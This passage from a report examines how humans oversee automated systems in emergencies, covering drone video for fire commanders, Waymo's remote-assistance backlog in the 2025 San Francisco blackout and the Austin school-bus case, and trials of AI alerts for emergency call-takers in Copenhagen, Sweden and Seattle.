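That alert is short enough to read in a crisis, but a commander with only one boat needs to know why the drone thinks it has found a person. A warm shape in a thermal image could also be a deer. He also needs to know what the drone did next, because if it stopped searching to hover over the shape, part of the river remains unsearched. A fuller version might read:

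- Drone 3: possible person in the water, from thermal camera at 21:14. Picture attached.
- Now: hovering above the position.
- Not searched: east bank below the bridge.

When a drone changes course, climbs or turns for home, the operator likewise mostly needs the reason and the consequence, such as "returning, battery low, no view of the rear of the building". Several of the NASA pilots wanted the assistant to give its reasons without being asked, which suggests that a "why" button is not enough. But long explanations would take up too much of the operator's attention, especially with four drones sending them.

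Cleland-Huang and Scheirer planned to evaluate the interface against ten common obstacles to situation awareness, but they give no results from user tests. Their work is good evidence of what firefighters and designers thought the screen should contain, though it does not establish that crews using the interface make better decisions.

### How live video can mislead a commander

Video is persuasive because people feel that they are seeing the scene for themselves, but their view depends on where the operator points the camera. From 60 metres up, a camera with a 60-degree view looking straight down covers a strip about 69 metres wide. If the operator zooms in to 10 degrees to look at a window, the strip shrinks to about 10 metres and the picture shows only 2 per cent of the ground it did before. A second person climbing onto the roof next door would be out of shot. Mine-rescue operators have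 the same problem with their "soda-straw" view, but an aerial picture can be more misleading because it looks like an overview.

Video delay matters less when a drone is watching a smoke column than when it is following a moving person. If the video is four seconds behind, someone running at five metres a second will be 20 metres from where they appear on screen, and the officer on the ground may search the wrong garden. The video needs a timestamp showing when the camera took the picture, just as a mine robot's gas readings do.

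Watching drone video on a tablet also takes a commander's eyes off the building. Movement and the most dramatic part of the picture attract his attention, and he may miss a firefighter's radio message or give too little thought to the rooms that no drone can see. One remedy is to have somebody else watch the video and tell him only what changes his plan.

False reassurance may do more harm than any of these. In Sterling Heights, Michigan, drones let firefighters assess calls before committing equipment, according to FireRescue1's *Mich. city launches first responder drone program for faster scene views* (2026). Suppose a department sends drones to 1,000 reported fires, of which 50 are real and ten of those are not yet visible from outside. The drones will find nothing on 960 calls, including the ten hidden fires. A chief who sent nobody to those 960 addresses would avoid 950 wasted journeys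 but miss ten fires. Sending one engine to each address instead of three would be safer.

Privacy concerns affect who can watch a drone's video. Departments can store and share it like any other footage, and EFF cites a leak of San Francisco police recordings in which drones watched innocent people for minutes without their knowledge. A department may respond by limiting who can open the live feed. That is reasonable, but if the police own the drone and don't give the fire commander access, the commander has to rely on the radio. Granting access only for the length of the incident would protect privacy better than a permanent login and still give the commander the view he needs.

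### Arrival times and results

Most published figures concern how quickly the drone arrives. FireRescue1's *Ariz. city launches 'Drone as First Responder' program for emergency calls* (2026) gives an expected arrival time for a joint police and fire programme that Tucson, Arizona, launched in December.

| City | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sterling Heights | As little as 20 seconds | Fastest launch from a dock |
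| Tucson | Two to three minutes | Expected arrival of the drone |
| Denver | Under three minutes for urgent calls, against an average of 14.5 minutes | Target set before the full launch |
| Gatlinburg | Often before the crews | Order of arrival, without times |

The Denver comparison needs particular care, because a drone that arrives after three minutes cannot put out a fire or stop bleeding. If officers still take 14.5 minutes, the caller waits just as long for help. The drone improves the response only if its video changes what people do, for instance if the crew goes to the right entrance or an ambulance leaves sooner.

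FireRescue1's *CPSE report examines Drone as First Responder program adoption* (2026) describes accredited fire departments that adjust their response according to live drone video. Police1 reports that many supposed guns in Chula Vista turned out not to be guns, and that this led to safer responses. These accounts make a benefit likely, but neither gives a measured effect on injuries, deaths or property damage.

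A fairer way to judge the effect of drones would be to compare calls that got one with calls for which the operator wanted one but every drone was busy. Using all calls without a drone would be misleading, because operators choose which calls get one. Weather would also distort that comparison, since the FAA's waiver requires three miles of visibility and crews may be slower in fog. Researchers could check how long the crews took to reach the patient or put water on the fire, how many vehicles went unnecessarily, and how often the video led a commander to send too little.

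## Robotaxis that overloaded their remote helpers in the San Francisco blackout

Robotaxi companies also employ remote staff to help many vehicles, but the staff do not steer the cars or watch them continuously. Waymo's cars drive themselves and contact a person only when the software cannot determine with confidence what to do. This works as long as few cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars sent requests faster than its staff could answer them, and some cars stood in the road waiting for a response.

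### What a remote operator does

In remote assistance, a distant person offers information or advice to a vehicle that keeps control of its own driving. Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the vehicle's software decides how to carry out the advice safely. Aurora, a trucking company that led the industry's work on defining remote assistance, was replying to Senator Edward Markey, who had asked seven companies about their remote staff. Waymo's reply describes its own system in more detail.

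Waymo calls its operators remote assistance agents. The software sends a request in ambiguous situations where more context might help, even if it could confidently carry on. The request goes to a free operator with the right certification. Some requests only involve checking whether the cabin is clean or empty, while others involve finding a path around an obstacle. An operator may also get a plain question, such as whether a bus is a school bus with its signals on. Operators usually answer within seconds and are then available for another request. Zoox, a competitor, told Markey that its operators can see and hear what the car does and see its planned next move.

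Meanwhile, the car's software remains in control and keeps working on its own solution. Waymo says that in the vast majority of cases the software finds one before the operator replies. The software can also reject or postpone advice. In one Waymo example, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

Waymo's operators cannot drive the cars. The company has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but by February 2026 it had used the tool only in training. Tesla allows its operators to drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort, to avoid waiting for a firefighter or an employee to move it. That could help in a blackout, but driving a car out of a junction would occupy an operator for much longer than answering a question.

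If a Waymo car loses its connection, it should find a suitable place to pull over. A car that has a good connection but gets no answer faces a different problem. Aurora's rule for this is that if nobody responds, for any reason, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. A city street full of stationary traffic has fewer places to do that.

### The afternoon of 20 December

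Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post published three days after the blackout, a car may also ask an operator to confirm that its choice is the safest. The company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. During the blackout, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but their requests came in a concentrated burst that created a backlog, and late answers added to the congestion.

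When a car was waiting for confirmation, an operator too busy to reply could have much the same effect as one who said no.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the consequences for emergency crews. The agency filed the comments with the state regulator on behalf of the city's police, fire and emergency management departments.

| Time | What happened |
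|---|---|
| 2:18 pm | Dispatchers sent firefighters to the burning substation. The first crew found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it to let other crews in. |
| 5:14 pm | Dispatchers sent an ambulance to a call near 7th Street. A disabled Waymo car stopped it on the way. |
| 5:28 pm | City staff phoned Waymo's hotline for first responders and asked the company to move the car. |
| 5:32 pm | Dispatchers sent crews to a fire near Grant Avenue and told robotaxi companies to avoid the area. They repeated the message at 5:37. |
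| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers phoned the hotline about a Waymo car that was completely blocking Grant Avenue. One fire unit could not get past. |
| 5:53 pm | A dispatcher was still on hold about the Grant Avenue car. |
| 5:55 pm | City staff called again to ask when a Waymo team would reach the car blocking the ambulance. Waymo suspended its service at about this time. |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city received its largest number of reports about robotaxis. |

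The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The delay on Grant Avenue was probably less serious, because another fire unit had reached the scene within four minutes. Suspending the service did not clear the streets immediately, because Waymo still had to park its cars and then return them to their depots in waves.

### Cars and stoppages

Waymo told the regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the outage area between noon and 11 pm. They had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, later wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, and a similar number appears in Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese's SB 1246 Advances, Putting Autonomous Vehicle Companies on the Hook*. Both seem to have mistaken stoppages for cars. The real average was

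1,593 / 829 = 1.9 stoppages per car

In 96 per cent of the stoppages, the car eventually drove on without anyone having to retrieve it. The other 4 per cent amounts to about 64 stoppages, which fits SFCTA's count of at least 63 manual retrievals.

The 96 per cent figure is less reassuring than it sounds because it includes stoppages of any length. A car that blocked a street for 40 minutes before driving away would count the same as one that waited two and a half minutes. Stopped Waymo cars held up public transport in at least seven incidents, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Waymo claimed confidentiality for its detailed records, so the city does not know how long most stoppages lasted or how many were on important emergency routes.

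The city's incomplete records list 42 robotaxi incidents between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 involved more than one robotaxi. SFMTA believes that staff were too busy to report many others. It also acknowledges that the outage itself caused much of the disruption, and that the large majority of emergency calls that day were unrelated to robotaxis.

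### How many operators would have been enough

The number of busy operators depends on how many cars need help, how often they need it and how long each answer takes. Suppose that 829 cars each send one request every 20 minutes, and that an operator takes 30 seconds to deal with it. On average, the number of busy operators is

cars × answer time / time between requests = 829 × 0.5 / 20 ≈ 21

If the cars keep meeting dark signals and each sends a request every three minutes, the number rises to

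829 × 0.5 / 3 ≈ 138

One operator can therefore serve about 40 cars in the first case but only six in the second, even though the cars and staff are the same. The usual fan-out calculation assumes that requests are independent, so it would not predict this difference.

In February 2026, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) put the number of operators on duty worldwide at about 70, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The company has not published its roster for the day of the blackout. If 70 operators had all been available to San Francisco, they could have given 140 answers a minute. Each of the 829 cars would then have received an answer every

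829 / 140 = 5.9 minutes

instead of every three. The extra 2.9 minutes would be waiting time, enough to turn a routine check into a stoppage of more than two minutes.

The result is very sensitive to the assumed answer time:

| Time per answer | Operators busy at one request per car every 20 minutes | Operators busy at one every 3 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 7 | 46 |
| 30 seconds | 21 | 138 |
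| 60 seconds | 41 | 276 |

The estimate also depends on how many cars were out at once, since 829 is the total over 11 hours. If half that number were out, each car sent a request every three minutes and each answer took 30 seconds, about 69 operators would be busy at any moment. That is still almost the entire worldwide staff, who also had other cities to look after.

Waymo's figure of 7,000 crossings is a useful check on the example. If all the crossings took place in the 217 minutes between the first fire dispatch and the suspension of service, the cars made about 32 a minute. Even if every crossing had required a 30-second answer, only 16 operators would have been busy on average. A steady stream of simple questions about traffic lights therefore does not explain the backlog. The requests may have bunched together, taken much longer to answer or come mostly from cars stuck in traffic,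 or only a few operators may have been free. The published figures do not show which of these explanations apply.

### Which car to help first

Poor management of the queue could also have made the delays worse. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written before Waymo published its explanation, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered three possibilities, which he labelled speculation. The outage might have cut off wireless communication, the cars might have rejected all the advice they received, or the company might have handled excess requests badly. Waymo's later account of a backlog fits the third best.

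Smith was struck by pictures of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Suppose four cars are lined up at a dark signal and all four have requested help. Only answering the front car's request can get the line moving. If the operators answer the other three first, they spend 90 seconds on cars that cannot go anywhere. Those cars may then need help again, so treating each request separately can create extra work when operators are busiest.

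A better queue would give priority to cars that are holding up others, and the highest priority to any car blocking an ambulance. At a hearing on 2 March 2026, Waymo told San Francisco's supervisors that it had created a system for prioritising operational problems, but did not say when it would have enough capacity to guarantee faster responses.

Under the industry's classification, a level 4, or highly automated, car must be able to reach a safe state without human help. Smith also argues that if a car stops in a traffic lane where a human driver would not, level 3 might be a better description. The classification matters because a company that has to plan for unanswered requests will design the car differently from one that assumes somebody will reply.

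### Dispatchers on hold

Waymo could track its cars, while the city's dispatchers knew where the fires and ambulances were. Deciding which car to move first required both sets of information. The city could message companies to avoid an area or phone the hotline. On Grant Avenue, a Waymo car was blocking the street 11 minutes after the first message, and the phone call did not quickly reach anyone who could move it.

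Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times between about 3 and 8 pm. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. They were already under strain, with 3,978 emergency calls that day compared with an average of 2,785. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo directly.

The hotline had failed before. On 8 June 2025, while the city's emergency operations centre was active, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response. The company dealt with the problem only after a text message from the mayor.

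Waymo told the March hearing that the surge in remote assistance requests had also delayed answers on the hotline, so the backup failed at the same time as the main system. One dedicated operator might have been enough to prevent those delays. Even counting time on hold, the city's calls took up 156 of 300 minutes, so someone answering only San Francisco's dispatchers would have been busy for about half the period. That person would still have needed the authority and the field staff to get a car moved.

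According to SFMTA, firefighters at the scene first try hand signals, then talk to the company through the car's speaker. If the company can't reposition the car remotely, it may release the controls so that a firefighter can drive it away. Most of these steps depend on reaching the company, and all of them take a firefighter away from the emergency.

### Waymo's fixes

Waymo apologised at the hearing. Its main technical fix is a software update that gives cars information about regional power cuts, so they can cross dark junctions more decisively. The company also promised better emergency planning and more training for hotline staff and first responders.

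Reducing the number of requests is likely to work better than hiring enough people to answer them all. In the queue example, going from a request every three minutes to one every 20 minutes reduces the number of operators needed by 117. But removing the checks could make the cars less safe, because a wrong guess at a dark junction in a crowded city is dangerous. How much less safe depends on how often operators caught something the software had missed. Waymo declined to tell Markey how often human input changes a car's plans, so outsiders can't judge the risk.

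City officials want companies to prepare emergency plans that match the size of their fleets, share them with local agencies and test them in joint exercises. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had called for planning that covered overwhelmed remote staff and blocked roads. Such planning would complement the software update, which deals with one kind of emergency. An earthquake could cause another kind, in which the traffic lights work but rubble blocks the street.

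### The school bus in Austin

Remote assistance can also fail when the answer arrives promptly. At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children. Its flashing red lights and two extended stop arms required approaching drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to do so.

The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An operator in Novi, Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the preliminary account from the US National Transportation Safety Board, reports that five other vehicles also passed the bus. There was no crash, and the board has not yet determined the cause of the incident.

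Waymo had told Markey that its software is designed to refuse unsafe path suggestions, based on conditions at the time. The Austin case does not strictly contradict this, because the operator supplied a fact, not a path. But Markey's staff reasonably cite the case against the broader assurance that cars will ignore dangerous advice.

The software can reject a bad path by comparing it with what the sensors detect, such as an approaching cyclist. A wrong answer to a factual question is harder to reject because the car asked when its own software was unsure. The road ahead may have looked clear, but the law requires drivers to wait because a child might step onto it.

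The car had been right to stop, so in this case the human made its behaviour worse. A more cautious system would account for the harm each possible mistake could do. Waiting unnecessarily beside a parked bus wastes a minute, but passing one that is loading children could kill someone, so the software could require a second operator to agree before the car drives on. If each operator were wrong once in 100 times and their errors were independent, both would be wrong once in 10,000. In practice they would be looking at the same pictures, so the improvement would be smaller.

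Questions about school buses are rare enough that a second operator could give an opinion on each one. Getting a second opinion on every dark traffic light would double the number of operators needed in the blackout example, from 138 to 276. Waymo also measures its operators partly on handling time, which could encourage hasty answers, although the board has not said whether haste played any part in Austin.

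In December 2025, a month before the January case, Waymo notified regulators of a recall to update the software of 3,067 cars because of earlier school-bus incidents. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports that another Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin on 25 March.

### The Senate inquiry

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, summarises the replies from the seven companies. All of them refused to disclose how often their cars need human help. Waymo was the only one with operators overseas. About half of its operators work in the Philippines and hold local driving licences.

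The inquiry emphasises distance and delay. Waymo's messages typically take 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an American centre, and 250 milliseconds for a centre abroad. That difference would matter for remote driving, but it is tiny compared with a wait of several minutes in a queue. The operator who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan, not abroad. A more serious problem is that the companies refuse to say how often their cars need help. Without this figure, a city cannot estimate how many operators would be needed to keep the cars moving in an emergency.

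In a letter on 31 March, Markey (2026) urged the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, to investigate. The FAA must approve any increase in the number of drones one police operator may fly, but the inquiry found no federal standards for remote assistance on the road.

### Rules for emergency scenes

California adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. They implement a 2024 state law, so they were not simply a reaction to the blackout. Companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Emergency officials can also close an area to robotaxis electronically, and a company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave.

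The two-minute limit applies to the company's instruction. Cars inside the area must also leave, but a car stuck in traffic may take much longer. On Grant Avenue, the limit would have required Waymo to act on the city's first message by 5:34 pm, nine minutes before dispatchers phoned about the blocked street.

The underlying law requires the person who answers the hotline to have situation awareness of all the company's cars on public roads. Nobody could literally do this for hundreds of cars. A realistic version would give that person a live map of stopped cars and emergency scenes, and a way to move the car the dispatcher is calling about. Answering within 30 seconds achieves little if the person must then wait in another queue to find out where the car is.

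Texas took a different approach with a law it passed in 2025. Companies have needed state authorisation to operate automated vehicles commercially since 28 May 2026, according to Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, and must file a plan for dealing with first responders. Texas DMV's (2026) application guidance requires them to certify that each vehicle can reach a "minimal risk condition" if a system fails. It is unclear whether that would cover a blackout, in which the cars' systems may work normally while their requests for remote help go unanswered.

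In July 2026, NHTSA warned the industry about a clear pattern of driverless cars interfering with first responders. Some had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond properly to flares, smoke or traffic cones. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that the agency called this a "functional insufficiency" and planned to meet developers by the end of the month. NHTSA did not set a staffing level or response time in the warning.

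### California's bill on operator ratios

A California bill, SB 1246, was the most direct attempt to prevent another backlog. An analysis for the California Legislature describes an earlier version that required at least one remote operator for every three robotaxis. For 829 cars, that would mean 276 operators. In the queue example, that is twice as many as were needed during the blackout and 13 times as many as were needed on an ordinary afternoon.

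Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* objected that a fixed ratio ignores how often cars actually request help. The criticism is fair because a car that needs help every hour should not require as many staff as one that needs it every three minutes. But a ratio based on average requests would have failed in the blackout, because the average did not predict the peak.

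Lawmakers dropped the ratio, and the governor signed the bill on 30 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces the final text, although the summary above it still describes the old ratio. From July 2028, companies must have enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions they identify in their own planning. They must also have enough staff to respond immediately whenever a car or an official needs remote support.

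This is a better target than one operator for every three cars, but it will be difficult to enforce because a company that does not anticipate a citywide blackout will underestimate its peak demand for remote help. The duty to respond immediately also has an exception for wider failures of the mobile network, which a long power cut could cause. The cars would then have to operate without remote help.

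The law also addresses the lack of shared information. If a problem affects a large part of a fleet, the company must immediately tell local dispatchers where the affected cars are and what condition they are in. It must also send technicians to cars that operators cannot recover remotely. SFCTA's *New State Laws Support the Portal and Set Rules for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that cities and counties can sue companies that do not comply.

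A company can be fined up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician. In the ambulance case, the city's two calls to the hotline were 27 minutes apart, so whether the fine would have applied depends on what the first caller asked for and when the car moved.

### Later disruptions

Two later events tested how Waymo copes when many cars get into trouble at once, but neither was a power cut, so neither tested the update for dark signals. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of its cars were stranded in heavy traffic in San Francisco's Presidio. Some ran out of charge and had to be towed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026), so more remote operators would not have helped those cars.

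*Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that several cars caused traffic jams on 18 November because they could not get through flooded streets. Waymo had some warning this time. The company said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before pausing the service at around 11 am, according to The Machine Record's incident registry entry, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*.

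Taking cars off the road early is probably the quickest way to prevent a backlog. In the queue example, cutting the fleet from 829 cars to 400 would reduce busy operators from 138 to 67. Zoox told Markey that it already monitors how busy its operators are and makes fewer cars available when necessary. A company has hours to do this when a storm is forecast, but a substation fire comes without warning, so the company would have to act on the first sharp rise in requests. During the blackout, Waymo suspended its service more than three and a half hours after the first fire crew had to move one of its cars.

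## Emergency call-takers and an AI that listens for cardiac arrest

Some emergency call centres have tried software that advises call-takers and leaves the decision to them. This is the reverse of the Austin case, in which a car acted on a person's wrong answer. The best-studied example analysed calls in Copenhagen in 2018 and 2019 for signs of cardiac arrest. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) found that the software detected more cardiac arrests than the call-takers did, but that showing them its alerts did not significantly improve their recognition of cardiac arrest.

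Cardiac arrests make up less than 1 per cent of Copenhagen's emergency calls, and call-takers miss about a quarter of them. According to *To explain or not to explain?*, which uses the AI system as a case study, survival is unlikely after 15 minutes without chest compressions (CPR). The caller often has to start compressions before an ambulance arrives.

### From first words to chest compressions

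In Copenhagen, emergency calls go first to the police, who transfer medical calls to a nurse or paramedic. The trial's term for this operator is "medical dispatcher", but "call-taker" is clearer here because, as *Strengthening the WHO Emergency Care Systems Framework* explains, technical dispatchers handle the vehicles.

Imagine a woman says her husband has collapsed in the kitchen. The police spend about 15 seconds handing over the call. The call-taker asks whether he is awake, and the woman says no, but he is making noises. Every second, the software recalculates the probability of cardiac arrest from everything she and the call-taker have said so far. When the probability passes a set threshold, a conspicuous alert appears on the call-taker's main screen. In the trial, the alert appeared after about 83 seconds on average.

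The call-taker still has to find out whether the man is breathing normally. People in cardiac arrest sometimes gasp, which a frightened caller can mistake for breathing. In *How likely is the patient to be in cardiac arrest?*, Perera, Riou and colleagues (2025) studied the words callers use for breathing. If the call-taker decides the man's heart has stopped, she sends an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician, then tells the woman where to put her hands and how to push.

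The software can interrupt the call-taker with an alert, but it cannot send an ambulance or speak to the caller. If the call-taker ignores the alert, the software does nothing further. The human still has the initiative, as with a robot that can only call for help, but here the software offers help to a person who may not know she needs it.

### The Copenhagen trial

Over 16 months, the software processed 169,049 calls. It missed a quarter of the centre's calls because its servers were too small and kept going down. It flagged 5,847 calls as possible arrests, and the researchers randomised 5,242 of them, showing the call-taker the alert in 2,581 and hiding it in the other 2,661. Call-takers could not tell calls with a hidden alert from calls that had not triggered one.

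The researchers then used a national registry to identify the patients who had really had a cardiac arrest. They removed the false alerts and some other calls, such as those in which somebody had started CPR before phoning. This left 654 calls.

| Measure | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the call-taker | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Average time to recognition | 1.71 min | 1.70 min |
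| CPR instructions started | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |
| Average time to CPR instructions | 2.52 min | 2.48 min |

None of the differences in recognition (p = 0.15), CPR instructions or timing was statistically significant. The counts give a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for recognition from 2 percentage points worse with alerts to 7 points better, so the trial does not prove that the alerts were useless. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a 10-point difference, but an improvement that large turned out to be impossible because call-takers without alerts already recognised 90.5 per cent of these arrests.

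The timings are stronger evidence that the alerts changed little. When call-takers could see the alert, they recognised the arrest an average of 20 seconds after it appeared. On calls where the alert was hidden, the average was 22 seconds after it would have appeared.

Across all the calls it processed, the software still found more cardiac arrests than call-takers did. Its sensitivity, the share of the 1,110 confirmed arrests it identified, was 85.0 per cent, compared with 77.5 per cent for call-takers. Its specificity, the share of other calls it correctly did not flag, was 97.4 per cent, compared with 99.6 per cent for call-takers. Only 17.8 per cent of the software's alerts were correct, compared with 55.8 per cent of call-takers' suspicions.

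### How much reliance an alert deserves

A detector can have high specificity and still be wrong most of the time it raises an alert. Take 10,000 calls, of which 100 concern a cardiac arrest, and software with 85 per cent sensitivity and 97 per cent specificity:

true alerts = 0.85 × 100 = 85

false alerts = 0.03 × 9,900 = 297

share of alerts that are right = 85 / (85 + 297) ≈ 22 per cent

The software is wrong about only 3 per cent of ordinary calls, but there are 99 times as many ordinary calls as arrests. In Copenhagen, arrests were even rarer, at 0.7 per cent of calls, which is the main reason the real figure was lower than 22 per cent.

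In this example, an alert raises the chance of an arrest from one in 100 to more than one in five, which is very high for an emergency call but too low for a diagnosis. How far the call-taker should rely on the alert depends on what she would do next. With 297 false alerts for every 85 true ones, an action is worthwhile if its benefit to a patient in cardiac arrest is more than 3.5 times (297 / 85) the harm of doing it needlessly. Asking again about the man's breathing takes a few seconds, so any alert justifies it. Sending a physician needlessly does more harm, because another patient may need that vehicle.

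Under the Copenhagen protocol, call-takers could either ignore the alert or send both vehicles immediately. A rule requiring them to ask one more question about breathing after every alert would probably have been easier to follow.

The 22 per cent also hides a large difference between alerts that agree with the call-taker and alerts that contradict her. If she already suspects an arrest, the alert adds nothing. Blomberg and colleagues calculated what would have happened if call-takers had obeyed every alert in the trial, including the hidden ones. They would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more full emergency responses to false alerts:

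1,519 / 54 ≈ 28 unnecessary responses per extra arrest

On these figures, only about 3 per cent of the alerts that would have changed a call-taker's decision were correct. The estimate is rough because one number counts recognised arrests and the other counts responses. Still, a call-taker could reasonably have concluded from experience that an alert contradicting her was nearly always false.

She could also have been applying the wrong standard. Those 1,519 responses would have raised the number of ambulances sent by just 2.7 per cent, or about three a day. A city with ambulances to spare might well accept that increase to give 54 people a better chance of survival.

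### Why a better detector may not improve the result

The software could only improve recognition by catching arrests that call-takers would otherwise have missed. Out of 100 arrests, it would flag 85. In the trial, call-takers without alerts missed 9.5 per cent of the flagged arrests, or eight of the 85. They would have missed 22.5 per cent, or 19, if their mistakes had been unrelated to the software's. With alerts, they missed 6.9 per cent, or about six. The alerts would therefore have helped around two patients in 100, though the difference might not have been real.

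People and software may struggle with the same calls. Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues (2023), in *When the machine is wrong*, examined the Copenhagen software's errors. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, report that the arrests it missed commonly involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing and language barriers, which would make those calls difficult for a human call-taker too.

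Overlap limits what alerts can achieve, but it does not explain why call-takers missed 22 arrests despite an alert on the screen. The trial recorded what they did and when, but did not test why they did it.

One possible reason is that the alert came only about 20 seconds before recognition on average, so call-takers may often have been about to ask the decisive question anyway. This could explain why recognition times did not change, but it does not explain the 22 missed arrests well unless their alerts appeared near the end of the call.

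False alarms are another possible explanation for why call-takers did not heed the alerts more often. Of the alerts they saw, 82 per cent were false. The whole centre received about five alerts a day, of which roughly one was a real arrest, so each call-taker had few chances to learn when to believe them. Researchers could test this explanation by varying the alert threshold between calls and checking whether call-takers heed alerts more often when they are rarer but more reliable.

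*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* highlights that the alert gave no reasons, which may also have made call-takers distrust it. Quoting the words behind the alert, such as "he's making a funny noise", might let a call-taker check it quickly. Blomberg and colleagues say they should have given more training. Both suggestions are plausible, but the trial didn't measure trust or compare different kinds of alert or training.

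Routine use could create the opposite problem. During the trial, the absence of an alert meant little because the computer withheld half of them. Once a centre shows every alert, call-takers may start to find a blank screen reassuring, even though the software misses 15 per cent of cardiac arrests.

Even perfect recognition would leave other delays. Call-takers who saw alerts recognised 93.1 per cent of the arrests but gave CPR instructions in only 64.8 per cent. Some of that gap was unavoidable because about one caller in ten was not beside the patient. The averages also suggest about 50 seconds passed between recognition and the first instructions, more than twice the 20 seconds an immediate response to the alert could have saved. Software that helped the caller get the patient flat on the floor might do more good than an earlier warning.

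### A trial in which dispatchers asked for advice

Few studies since the Copenhagen trial have measured whether such software helps the people using it. Lee and colleagues searched for research published from January 2021 to August 2026 and found 18 studies, only two of them randomised trials. In a Swedish study they describe, software recognised cardiac arrests after a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 for dispatchers. This confirms the Copenhagen researchers' finding that the software can be faster.

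The second randomised trial, *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), studied two Swedish centres at times when several low-priority patients were waiting for one ambulance. The software estimated each patient's risk from details such as age, coded answers to the nurse's questions and typed notes, rather than by listening to calls.

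When an ambulance became free, the dispatcher selected the waiting patients and pressed a button to compare them. In half the cases, the screen marked the patient at highest risk, in red if the model's confidence was high and in orange otherwise. The dispatcher discussed the choice with the nurses before sending the ambulance. The researchers expected some dispatchers to press the button again if no advice appeared, so they programmed the system to consistently show or withhold advice for the same group of patients.

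The trial covered 1,245 of these situations. The researchers counted a decision as correct if the ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs later proved worst, or if the patients' vital signs were equally bad. Dispatchers were right 68.3 per cent of the time with the advice and 62.5 per cent without it (p = 0.047), a difference of about one correct decision in every 17.

This benefit is modest and only just statistically significant. The researchers stopped before reaching their planned 1,500 cases, partly because the study had to be included in a doctoral thesis, and Lee and colleagues rate its risk of bias as high. The result also covers only who got the first ambulance, not whether patients recovered.

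Even so, the arrangement had three advantages over Copenhagen's. The advice appeared when the dispatcher had asked for it and had a choice to make. One of the patients would get the ambulance anyway, so following bad advice did not mean sending an extra vehicle. Rarity was also less of a problem because the software had to rank a few patients against one another instead of finding one arrest among more than a hundred calls. The two trials differ in too many ways to show which of these advantages mattered.

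### Prompts to send less help in Seattle

Seattle's fire department uses call-listening software from Corti, a Danish company, to identify people who may not need an ambulance. Since December 2023, the software has analysed every medical call to 911 and prompted dispatchers to transfer some callers to a nurse line in Texas. Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, reports that transfers rose by 32 per cent. Corti had put the increase at 50 per cent in a news release, a figure the department later corrected.

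The increase suggests that dispatchers act on some prompts, although a rise over time could have other causes. Michael Sayre, the department's medical director and a co-author of the Copenhagen trial, had hoped the prompts would make dispatchers use the nurse line more consistently, but that did not happen.

Transferring more callers is an improvement only if they are the right callers. A false alert in Copenhagen could send an ambulance to someone who does not need it, while a false prompt in Seattle could leave a seriously ill person without a fast response. Callers on the nurse line can wait hours for an ambulance, and the city does not track how long. In 2022, before the prompts began, one woman waited more than ten hours and died without receiving care, according to a lawsuit that the ambulance company later settled.

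Beekman reports in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage* that the fire chief told councillors the decision still rests with the dispatcher. But this is a weak safeguard if dispatchers accept wrong prompts. The department could check for this by counting how many transferred callers later needed urgent treatment, separately for calls with and without a prompt. In May 2026, it had no figures to share on whether the AI improved outcomes. The University of Washington is now evaluating the programme. Sayre has already said the next step is to use the prompts for more serious calls, but that expansion would be better left until the evaluation is finished.

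### Language models that transcribe, translate and triage

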